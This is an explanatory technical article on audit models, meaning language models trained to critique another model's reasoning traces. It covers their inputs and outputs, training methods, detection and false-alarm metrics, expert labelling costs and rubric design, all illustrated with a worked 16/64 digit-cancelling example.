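# Audit models: training a judge to critique another model's reasoning

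## What an audit model reads and what it returns

An audit model is a language model trained to read another model's written reasoning, point out errors in it and return a verdict. The model it inspects is called the policy model, or policy, a reinforcement learning term for the system that acts and that further training may change. A policy usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The name "audit model" comes from *RADO* (2026), by Tan, Chu and colleagues. Other researchers build much the same thing under other names.

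Researchers build audit models because a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a proof often has no final number to check.

### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a question asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and the policy writes this trace:

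1. The fraction to simplify is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 in the top and a 6 in the bottom, so the sixes cancel.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, because 16 goes into 64 four times, but cancelling the 6s is invalid because 6 is a digit of both numbers, not a factor of them. The same move turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. Apart from trivial cases such as dropping a final zero from both numbers, it works for only four two-digit fractions below one (the others are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). The trace therefore passes a check of its final answer but fails a check of its reasoning. This matters in training because a policy rewarded for cancelling digits here will get nearly every other fraction wrong by the same method.

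### Inputs

An audit model normally receives the question and the trace. Developers can also add a reference answer, a rubric or the results of tool calls.

A reference answer shows whether the final answer is right. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a proposed answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key. In the example, the key gives 1/4, but it doesn't show whether cancelling the sixes was a valid step.

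A rubric is a written list of criteria, with score levels or points. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that reads a problem, a proof and a rubric, with no reference solution. The rubric assigns a score of 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to proofs with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to proofs with fatal errors or critical gaps. Grading without a reference solution is harder, but it is the only option for unsolved problems.

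Tool results are the output of a web search, a calculator or a program that the audit model calls while it works. Their value depends on what the audit model asks for. If the reasoning reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, a calculator that returns 0.25 for 16 ÷ 64 only confirms the answer. Trying the same rule on 13/39 exposes the error, because cancelling the 3s gives 1/9, which is about 0.11, while 13/39 is about 0.33.

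Some audit models also take another judge's evaluation of the trace as input and predict whether that evaluation is right.

### Outputs

The same finding can come back in several forms.

| Output | On the 16/64 trace |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole trace | 0, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Separate scores for reasoning and answer | Reasoning 0, answer 1 |
| A label for each step | Step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect, step 3 incorrect |
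| Position of the first error | Step 2 |
| Written critique | "Step 2 removes the digit 6 as if it were a common factor. It is not a factor of 16 or of 64, so the step is invalid even though the result is true." |
| Suggested repair | "Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4." |

The label on step 3 depends on whether a step that follows from an earlier mistake counts as incorrect. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, and any such step counts as incorrect. A more lenient grader would pass step 3 because it accurately reports what is left once the sixes are gone. Under the strict convention, one incorrect step also makes the whole response incorrect. Step labels therefore determine both the position of the first error and the overall verdict, while an overall verdict of 0 doesn't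 show where the first error is.

Researchers sort these systems partly by output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys reward models, whose scores serve as the reward when a policy trains. An outcome reward model gives one score based on the final answer. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a remedy for the outcome model's failure to assess anything before the answer. Many models of both types replace the language model's text output with a layer that outputs a number, but a judge that writes critiques keeps the text output. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examines a set-up in which the judge writes out its own checking and then gives a one-word verdict.

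An outcome reward model passes the 16/64 trace. A process reward model may pass it too, depending on where its training labels came from. If people labelled each step for correctness, the cancelling step should score low. Many developers avoid that expense by sampling continuations from each step and counting how often they reach the right final answer. Nearly every continuation from "the sixes cancel" ends at 1/4, so this method gives the bad step a high label. Pandit and colleagues criticize process reward models more generally for measuring whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct. A judge that writes critiques may also miss the error, but it has to give a reason, which someone else can check.

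Researchers name these systems more loosely than these distinctions suggest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats "verifier model" as a common synonym for reward model, and Pandit and colleagues call their text-writing judges generative critics. The terms critic, verifier, judge and audit model overlap heavily, so a system's name is a poor guide to its inputs and outputs. In the broad sense, an audit model is any model trained to inspect a trace, or another judge's evaluation of one, and to return a critique, a verdict or both.

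### Why checking may be easier than solving

Training a separate judge makes most sense if judging is easier than the policy's own task. The usual argument is that a reasoning trace is sound only if every step holds, so a single failure is enough to refute it. Tan and colleagues say that an error can be local while correctness must be global. They conclude that flawed traces, which are plentiful, can teach a judge, whereas a policy mostly learns from fully correct traces, which are scarce on hard problems. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the related intuition that a solver must discover the chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker is given it.

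Checking an answer is easier than producing it for some tasks but not others. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, as Wei points out, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

The argument also has a gap. One error is enough to refute a trace, so a refutation is short to state, but the error can still be hard to find, and an audit model that accepts a trace has to rule out an error in every step. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose that the real difference in difficulty is within checking, between finding an error, which requires searching the whole solution, and confirming a named error, which is a narrow question. They tested this on research-level mathematics with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The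 model's AUROC, which measures how well scores separate good cases from bad ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. This suggests that checking is much easier once the suspected error has been located.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation. Experts annotated entire proofs because the earliest mistake is often trivial and the damaging one comes later. In the 16/64 example, cancelling the sixes is fatal because it is the only inference in the trace. If the first line had misprinted the fraction as 16/46 but the later lines had used 16/64, that slip would be recoverable.

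To compare checking with solving, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On most problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence that checking is easier than it looks, because a judge that marks every step correct is right about every correct step, so its grading accuracy already equals the share of steps written correctly. To exceed that share, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. On the same benchmark, weak judges did mark almost everything correct, and better judges tended to be better solvers. The claim that checking is easier is best treated as a hypothesis, to be tested by measuring how many errors audit models catch.

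### Four training methods

Developers use the same few methods on audit models and on policies.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an audit model, the input *x* might be the question and the 16/64 trace, and the target *y* the critique in the table followed by the score 0. Training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

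where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token given the input and the target text so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as the stage that teaches format and the basis of following instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs rather than on target text. A scorer rates each output, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score might come from a human-preference model, an answer key or an audit model. An audit model can also be trained this way, for instance with a reward for matching an expert's verdict. Most recipes also penalize drifting too far from the starting model.

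Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs to the same input, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. As *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, it needs no separate reward model, because the policy trains on the pairs directly. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

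averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays tied to the copy. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred output, relative to the copy, by more than it raises the rejected one. A pair could consist of a critique that names the cancelled sixes and one that praises the trace.

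Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one input and scores each against the others. Output *i* with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and the update favours outputs with positive advantage, within limits on how far one update can move the model. Comparing within the group saves the memory of a second network to estimate expected reward. Suppose a policy writes four traces for 16/64, two that cancel the sixes and two that divide by 16. A reward for the final answer gives all four a 1, so no trace stands above the group mean and the policy learns nothing from them. An audit model that catches the error gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Only in this case does training push against cancelling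 digits.

### Measuring whether the verdicts are right

Two rates measure how well an audit model tells flawed traces from sound ones. The detection rate *D* is the share of flawed traces that it rejects. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of sound traces that it rejects. Papers that treat a sound trace as the "positive" case call *D* the true negative rate and *F* the false negative rate. In those papers, the share of sound traces that the model accepts, 1 − *F*, is the true positive rate.

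Plain accuracy can hide a failure in either rate. If 90 traces in 100 are sound, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and detects nothing. Nie and colleagues raise the opposite case: where valid solutions are rare, rejecting everything scores well. Balanced F1 guards against both by taking the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the acceptance rate on sound traces:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2D(1-F)}{D + (1-F)}.$$

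A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything gets a balanced F1 of 0, and one that flips a coin gets 50 out of 100. Ordinary F1 uses precision where balanced F1 uses the detection rate, though some benchmarks label the balanced version "F1". On the proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid ones and rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. The simple average of those rates is about 67, and balanced F1 is 54.4.

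A single figure can still mislead, so the two rates should appear beside it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured a language model checking its own answers on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The model would look like an excellent judge from its rejections alone, which were nearly always correct, but it flagged only 9–13% of the wrong answers.

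An audit model can also reach a correct verdict for a false reason. If only the verdict is scored, a model that rejects the 16/64 trace by claiming the answer should be 1/3 is credited with a detection. When Kong and colleagues also required the stated reasons to agree with the experts' annotations, the average detection rate across models fell by 12.3 points.

The wording of the request also affects the measurement. Pandit and colleagues asked models either for the position of the first error or for a label on every step, and in the second case they derived the position from the labels. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 and lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

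Neither rate gives the chance that an accepted trace is sound, because that also depends on the policy. If a share *a* of the policy's traces is sound, the formula in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) becomes

$$\frac{a(1-F)}{a(1-F) + (1-a)(1-D)}.$$

The share of accepted traces that are sound depends on the policy as well as the audit model. For example, an audit model might detect 60% of flawed traces and accept 90% of sound ones. If 80% of a policy's traces are sound, 90% of the accepted traces are sound. If only 20% of the policy's traces are sound, that share drops to 36%.

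## Labels written by human experts

The most direct way to teach a model to find errors is to show it errors that experts have found. Experts can give a reasoning trace an overall rating, mark its steps, write a critique, or rate critiques written by a model. An overall rating shows only that something is wrong. A marked step also shows where the error is, and a critique explains why it is an error and gives the audit model a text to imitate. More informative labels usually take experts longer to produce.

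### The first large set of critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's language models on tens of thousands of critiques written by people. The critiques were mostly of summaries, because models at that time rarely wrote long reasoning traces. A labeller asked about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and the model answered in up to a paragraph. In one example, the model answered that a story narrated by a Minecraft character was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game.

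One model learned six tasks together. The counts are training examples for summaries.

| Task | Model reads | Model writes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | Answer | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Whether the answer has flaws (yes or no) | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question, answer | A critique | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful (yes or no) | 41,724 |
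| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A better answer | 14,323, shared with direct refinement |
| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer | (see above) |

The researchers collected the data in rounds because most of the tasks needed a model's output as input. Labellers first wrote answers, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labellers then criticized and improved that model's answers. After another round of training, labellers judged the new model's critiques. Most of the critiques therefore dealt with mistakes a model had actually made.

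Each training example joined the passage, question, answer and critique into one text, but the loss counted only the tokens in the human-written critique. In the SFT formula given earlier, the passage, question and answer belong to *x* and the critique to *y*. Without this masking, the model would also have learned to reproduce the flawed answer.

To test whether the critiques were useful, the researchers asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some labellers saw up to eight critiques from the model and others saw none. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, though most of the extra flaws were minor. Some of the gain could have come from labellers accepting false critiques, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27%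 for unassisted labellers. The share of critiques that the summary's author considered valid barely changed (71% with help, 73% without). Labellers found the model's critiques helpful much less often than critiques written by people.

The model also seemed to detect more than it could explain. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. One used the probability that the model gave to "yes, this has flaws", and the other had the model write a critique of each answer and had people judge how serious the flaw was. On summaries, the probability worked better, and its advantage did not shrink as models got larger. The researchers suggest that models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words. They also suggest that the model may recognize the style of a labeller whose answers often draw criticism. On artificial tasks, the probability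 worked better for a logic puzzle but worse for addition and reading comprehension. An audit model's verdict can be better than its written critique, so each needs its own test.

These results come from 2022 models trained only by SFT, on a task that people find fairly easy. OpenAI's CriticGPT later applied the approach to code and added reinforcement learning. General-purpose models have also become much better judges. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 scored 89.3% at judging whether proofs were correct and human graders scored 90.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Models do not match experts on harder material. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade model-written proofs at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. The strongest judge tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

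Human annotators now commonly get help from models when labelling. Kong and colleagues showed their annotators several model-written assessments of each proof and told them not to trust these assessments by default.

### Marks on individual steps

PRM800K, the best-known set of step labels, also comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected it for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers read solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition problems. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

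The raw dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish, the researchers had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained a process reward model to predict the label after each step, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. In a smaller controlled comparison, where this reward model supplied the labels instead of humans, training on step labels worked better than training on whole-solution labels at every dataset size tested.

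Labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current best reward model. These solutions are informative because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. Lightman and colleagues estimated, again using a model in place of people, that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The drawback is that only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, so labellers would rarely have seen a trace like the 16/64 one, where a bad step leads to a true result.

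For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. On the 16/64 trace, they would label step 1, mark step 2 negative and leave step 3 unlabelled. The researchers chose this rule partly because anyone judging whether a solution is correct has to look for a first mistake anyway, so marking its position adds little work. The rule also kept the comparison with whole-solution labels fair, because the step labels on a flawed solution added only the position of the first mistake.

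Later annotators have often continued past the first error. If a trivial slip comes before the damaging mistake, annotators following the first-error rule label only the slip, and the audit model never learns that the later step was wrong. Kong and colleagues' experts therefore read the whole proof, though they need not list errors after the first fatal one. Pandit and colleagues asked their annotators to mark every step.

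### What the labels cost

Researchers have reported labelling times for several kinds of trace. *ProofVerifier* (2026) gives how long people took to check 864 proofs by hand. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of labelling agent traces in two earlier datasets. These traces record a model's actions and tool calls as well as its reasoning. Some of the times below come from dividing reported totals.

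| Source | What people supplied | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | A label on every step of an olympiad-level solution | 90 minutes to grade, 63 to review |
| *MAADBench*, first dataset | Labels on an agent trace, with four rounds of checking | 115 minutes |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | A score, a justification and marked errors for a university-level proof | About 45 minutes |
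| *MAADBench*, second dataset | Labels on an agent trace | 27.5 minutes per annotator |
| *ProofVerifier* | A check of one proof | About 6 minutes |

The times vary widely because the tasks differ. The proofs that took six minutes to grade came in batches of 48 for the same problem, so a grader could study each problem once and reuse that understanding. The olympiad solutions averaged about nine steps and took roughly 16 minutes a step.

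*MAADBench* estimates that labeling the two agent datasets costs about $38 and $9.20 a trace at $20 an hour. At the same rate, each olympiad solution would cost about $51, but that estimate is probably too low because 35 of the 52 annotators had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. At these prices, a test set of a few hundred traces is affordable, but a training set on the scale of PRM800K would cost millions of dollars.

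One response is to have models write the labels and people check samples. For *ProofVerifier*, people spent under 100 hours auditing slices of a training set of about 20,000 proofs, against an estimated 1,200 hours or more to label all of it by hand. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two language models label each trace first. Where they agree, people check only a sample, and where they differ slightly, two people label every trace. In the sample, the human annotators agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions and over 85% of error types, but these were the easy cases, on which the models had already agreed.

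### When experts disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two experts give the same label. It can look high for a bad reason. If errors are rare, two annotators who mostly answer "no error" will agree most of the time without agreeing on a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

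*AlphaDiana* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Two people reviewed agents' traces and decided whether each trace contained each type of error on a list. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

For grades on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, higher than that of any model in the study. Experts usually agree more often on a verdict of correct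 or incorrect, which carries less information than a grade. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% for competition mathematics. Part of the difference comes from the scale, because graders who choose 5 and 6 may well agree that the proof is incomplete.

When experts disagree, an audit model trained on their verdicts minimizes its loss by predicting the share of experts who would give each verdict. If seven experts in ten would reject a trace, the best prediction is a 0.7 probability of rejection. That score might mean that the trace has an error three experts in ten would miss, or that everyone sees the same small gap and three in ten would forgive it. Written critiques can't be averaged this way. If one expert objects to step 2 and another to step 5, SFT makes both critiques more likely, and the model will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other.

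Label errors also distort the measured performance of a finished audit model, particularly when flawed traces are rare. Suppose 10 traces in 100 are flawed and experts mislabel 5% of each kind. On average, they label 9.5 of the flawed traces and 4.5 of the sound ones as flawed. A perfect audit model would flag only the 9.5 traces that are actually flawed, so its detection rate would appear to be 9.5 out of 14, or 68%.

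Researchers reduce disagreement by training annotators and having more than one person label each trace. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and kept testing them during the work. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts first graded the same 108 solutions and discussed their differences. Two experts then graded more than 40% of the solutions in the main datasets and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Gonzalez and colleagues gave each problem to two experts where possible and brought in a third to settle disputes.

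*AudioProcessBench* discarded a trace if three annotators all gave different labels. This makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes the hardest cases. An audit model trained and tested only on the traces that were kept may look more reliable than it will be in use.

### Rating a critique instead of writing one

Rating a critique takes less work than writing an ideal one, because the rater mostly checks an error that someone else has already located. Nie and colleagues found that this narrower task is easier for a model, but they did not test people.

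In Saunders and colleagues' data collection, labellers who judged helpfulness saw 8 to 16 model critiques of each answer, so one careful reading of a passage could yield about a dozen ratings. This helps explain why the training set has 2.7 times as many ratings as written critiques. The ratings also helped the model revise its own answers. Revisions made with a critique beat those made without one only when the researchers first picked the best of several critiques by predicted helpfulness.

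Ratings are cheaper but not clearly more reliable. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better, no more often than they agreed on the better of two answers. Ratings also miss any error that none of the critiques mentions. To catch some of these errors, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers who found no critique helpful whether a helpful one was possible, and if so, let them write it. Because a rating contains no text to imitate, it can teach a model to prefer its better critiques only if the model can already write some good ones.

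## How rubrics are written and taught to a judge

An expert's label covers only one trace, but a rubric describes the standard the expert used, so a judge can apply it to traces that no expert has read. This works only if the criteria are right and the judge applies them as written, and researchers have found problems with both.

### From a criterion to a training example

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) list four properties of a good criterion. It has an explicit condition for passing, makes sense without outside material, tests a single requirement and does not refer to other criteria. Their judge sees one response and one criterion but not the question, so it could apply "the final answer is 1/4" but not "the final answer is correct". They label each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

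Three criteria on this pattern could cover the 16/64 question:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on the trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rewriting of the fraction uses a rule that holds for all fractions | 5 | Fail | Step 2 cancels the digit 6, a move that would turn 13/39 into 1/9 |
| The final answer is 1/4 | 3 | Pass | Step 3 gives 1/4 |
| The trace copies the fraction correctly as 16/64 | 1 | Pass | Step 1 gives 16/64 |

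The weighted score is the weight of the criteria that the trace passes, divided by the total weight. With $v_k$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k} = \frac{5 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1}{5 + 3 + 1} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

The weights determine which traces score higher. Suppose another trace divides 16 and 64 by 4 and stops at 4/16. Its method is sound but its answer is not in lowest terms, so it fails only the second criterion and scores 6/9, or 0.67. With equal weights, both traces would score 2/3, and training a policy on the score would not favour the sound method. A judge that has to accept or reject traces also needs a cutoff score, or a rule to reject any trace that fails a critical criterion.

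Each row of the table gives one SFT training example. The input *x* is the question, the trace and the criterion, and the target *y* is the reason followed by the verdict. If a criterion has several score levels, the input also describes each level. The first criterion could award 1 if every rewriting is valid and explained, 0.5 if a valid rewriting lacks an explanation, and 0 if any rewriting is invalid, similar to the three-level proof rubric of DeepSeekMath-V2. The training set also needs traces that pass each criterion, such as one that divides by 16, because a judge trained only on failures for a criterion can lower its loss by failing every trace on it.

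Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so many developers have a language model write them. To find bad criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and compare how often each model's answers pass. They delete a criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 points higher. When used to rank answers, their rubrics agreed with expert-written ones 9% better than the best rival method did. The third criterion above would probably survive the pass-rate test but add little, because almost any model copies the fraction correctly. The test also assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is reasonable on average but can be wrong for a particular question.

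### Prometheus

An early model trained to apply rubrics was Prometheus. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, wanted an open model that could score an answer against any rubric a user supplied, a job for which researchers then relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to produce nearly all the training data:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each with one criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5.
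2. GPT-4 received four of these at a time as examples and produced new rubrics and paraphrases, which brought the total to 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which the rubric could apply, such as a request for advice on city traffic.
4. For each of the 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one to merit each score, and feedback explaining the score. It also wrote a second top-scoring answer to serve as a reference.

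The dataset contained 100,000 answers with feedback, divided evenly into 20,000 at each score so that the model would not learn to favour particular scores. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Given the instruction, answer, rubric and reference answer, the model learned to write the feedback and then the score.

GPT-4 wrote the flawed answers on instruction, so a score-2 answer in this dataset imitates a weak one. Saunders and colleagues' critiques, in contrast, mostly dealt with mistakes a model made while trying to answer well. A judge trained on imitations may learn to recognize flaws that are easier to spot than real ones.

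Human raters scored 45 answers, each under a different rubric. The larger Prometheus model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none), compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The raters also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. When they rejected it, they usually found it too critical. These results are weak evidence about auditing reasoning, because the human evaluation left out mathematics and coding questions.

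Prometheus also did much worse on data unlike its training data. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's on new examples generated the same way as the training data, but only about 0.47 on three other benchmarks. On those benchmarks, repeated runs of GPT-4 correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95.

Kim and colleagues retrained the smaller model with parts of the data missing. The figures are correlations with GPT-4's scores.

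| Training data | New rubrics, same recipe | Vicuna Bench, an outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt Prometheus's performance the most. With a reference, the judge can compare two texts instead of working out the answer itself. An audit model for unsolved problems has no reference, so the same recipe would probably do worse there than Prometheus's results suggest. The written feedback also helped, which supports training on reasons as well as scores.

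Prometheus 2 followed in 2024, and later judges have moved away from the original approach. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025) describes ARJudge, a fine-tuned model that writes its own criteria for each question and checks answers with code as well as text. It outperformed earlier fine-tuned evaluators. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) counts J1 and Think-RM among the state of the art. Both reason before giving a verdict, and their developers trained them with GRPO rather than on example feedback alone.

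### Rubrics built from observed errors

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) based their rubrics on mistakes that models had made, whereas Prometheus's rubrics began with what researchers considered important. They collected reasoning traces in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering and kept those that ended in a wrong answer. Because reasoning models often explore ideas and then drop them, a language model shortened each trace to the steps that influenced the answer. The model then compared the shortened trace with the correct solution and described what had gone wrong.

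Each error became a rubric item with a short description, a keyword and details of how to recognize it in another trace. Each subject's list had 234 to 296 items. Using the whole list would be unwieldy, so the judge first picks the keywords that fit a trace and then checks only the items under them. The judge rejects the trace if any item applies.

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune. The table compares the model's performance with and without a rubric. The false alarm rates can be calculated from the detection rates and balanced accuracies that Sanders and colleagues report.

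| Subject | Detection rate, without → with rubric | False alarm rate, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12% → 63% | 0% → 28% |
| Mathematics | 16% → 61% | 9% → 44% |
| Chemical engineering | 78% → 83% | 42% → 40% |

Without a rubric, the judge accepted nearly every coding and mathematics trace. With one, it caught far more errors but also rejected many more good traces. Balanced F1 in mathematics rose from about 27 to 58, not far above the 50 that a coin flip would score. The test sets were small (73 to 158 traces), and the gains did not all carry over to other settings. When the open-weight model Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the rubric, the detection rate in coding rose from 27% to 85%, but balanced accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. On philosophy and psychology questions, the rubric raised Claude's detection rate from 23% to 34% and left balanced accuracy almost unchanged.

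Much of the difficulty lies in applying the rubric. Even when the judge graded the same traces the rubric items came from, it rejected only 43% to 66% of the wrong ones, often failing to match the rubric's description of an error to the trace.

In this study, a "flawed" trace is one with a wrong final answer, so the 16/64 trace would never contribute an item, although the same mistake on 13/39 would. If a judge used that item to reject the 16/64 trace, it would be right about the reasoning, but the rejection would count as a false alarm in the study's scoring. Some of the false alarms in the table may be of this kind.

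Sanders and colleagues also used the rubric in reinforcement learning, where a smaller judge, Amazon Nova Lite, applied it to reward a policy, Qwen3-4B. The policy solved 5.5% of competition mathematics problems before this training. It reached 10.5% with rewards from the judge alone, 15.2% with rewards from the judge and rubric, and 16.1% with rewards from an answer key. The paper's headline gain of 45% is the relative difference between 10.5% and 15.2%, or 4.7 percentage points. These scores are the best at any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated. The rubric came close to the answer key with less than a fifth as many known answers. In coding, the policy went from solving none of 80 test problems to solving two.

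### Invented criteria and double penalties

A rubric can also make a good judge give bad verdicts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* while building a judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions and screenshots, and a language model writes a rubric for each task.

One common fault was phantom criteria, which are requirements that the task never stated. In one task, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The rubric also awarded points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. The same work earned 5 out of 6 and passed under a corrected rubric without those three criteria.

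A rubric for simplifying 16/64 could go wrong in the same way by requiring the trace to name 16 as the greatest common divisor. A trace that divides by 4 twice is just as valid but would lose points. To prevent this, Rosset and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to include only what the task needs.

Criteria that depend on one another cause a different problem, because an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. Under a naive rubric, it would lose points for the choice and again for the net worth. Rosset and colleagues instead judge each criterion by the information the agent had at that point, so it still earns points for reporting Timberlake's net worth accurately.

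The 16/64 rubric would have this problem if it had a fourth criterion, with weight 5, requiring the final answer to rest on a valid simplification. The score would fall from 4/9 to 4/14 (0.29), even though the trace contains no new mistake. The strict convention of *Hard2Verify* suits a verdict on the whole trace, but in a weighted sum it makes the penalty depend on how many later steps use the error.

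Rosset and colleagues have the rubric written from the task alone, before the judge sees the agent's record, because a single call to a language model that both wrote and scored the rubric tended to produce criteria that fitted what the agent had done. They also remove a criterion from both the points earned and the points available if it depends on a condition that turns out to be false. For example, a criterion about reporting a seat price may apply only if a direct flight exists.

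By an informal estimate, better rubrics accounted for about half of the judge's improvement in agreement with human labels. On 140 tasks labelled by experts, the finished judge rejected 99% of the failures but also 32% of the successes. The judge may suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding failures, but it would discard many good examples.

### Training a judge to reject a bad rubric

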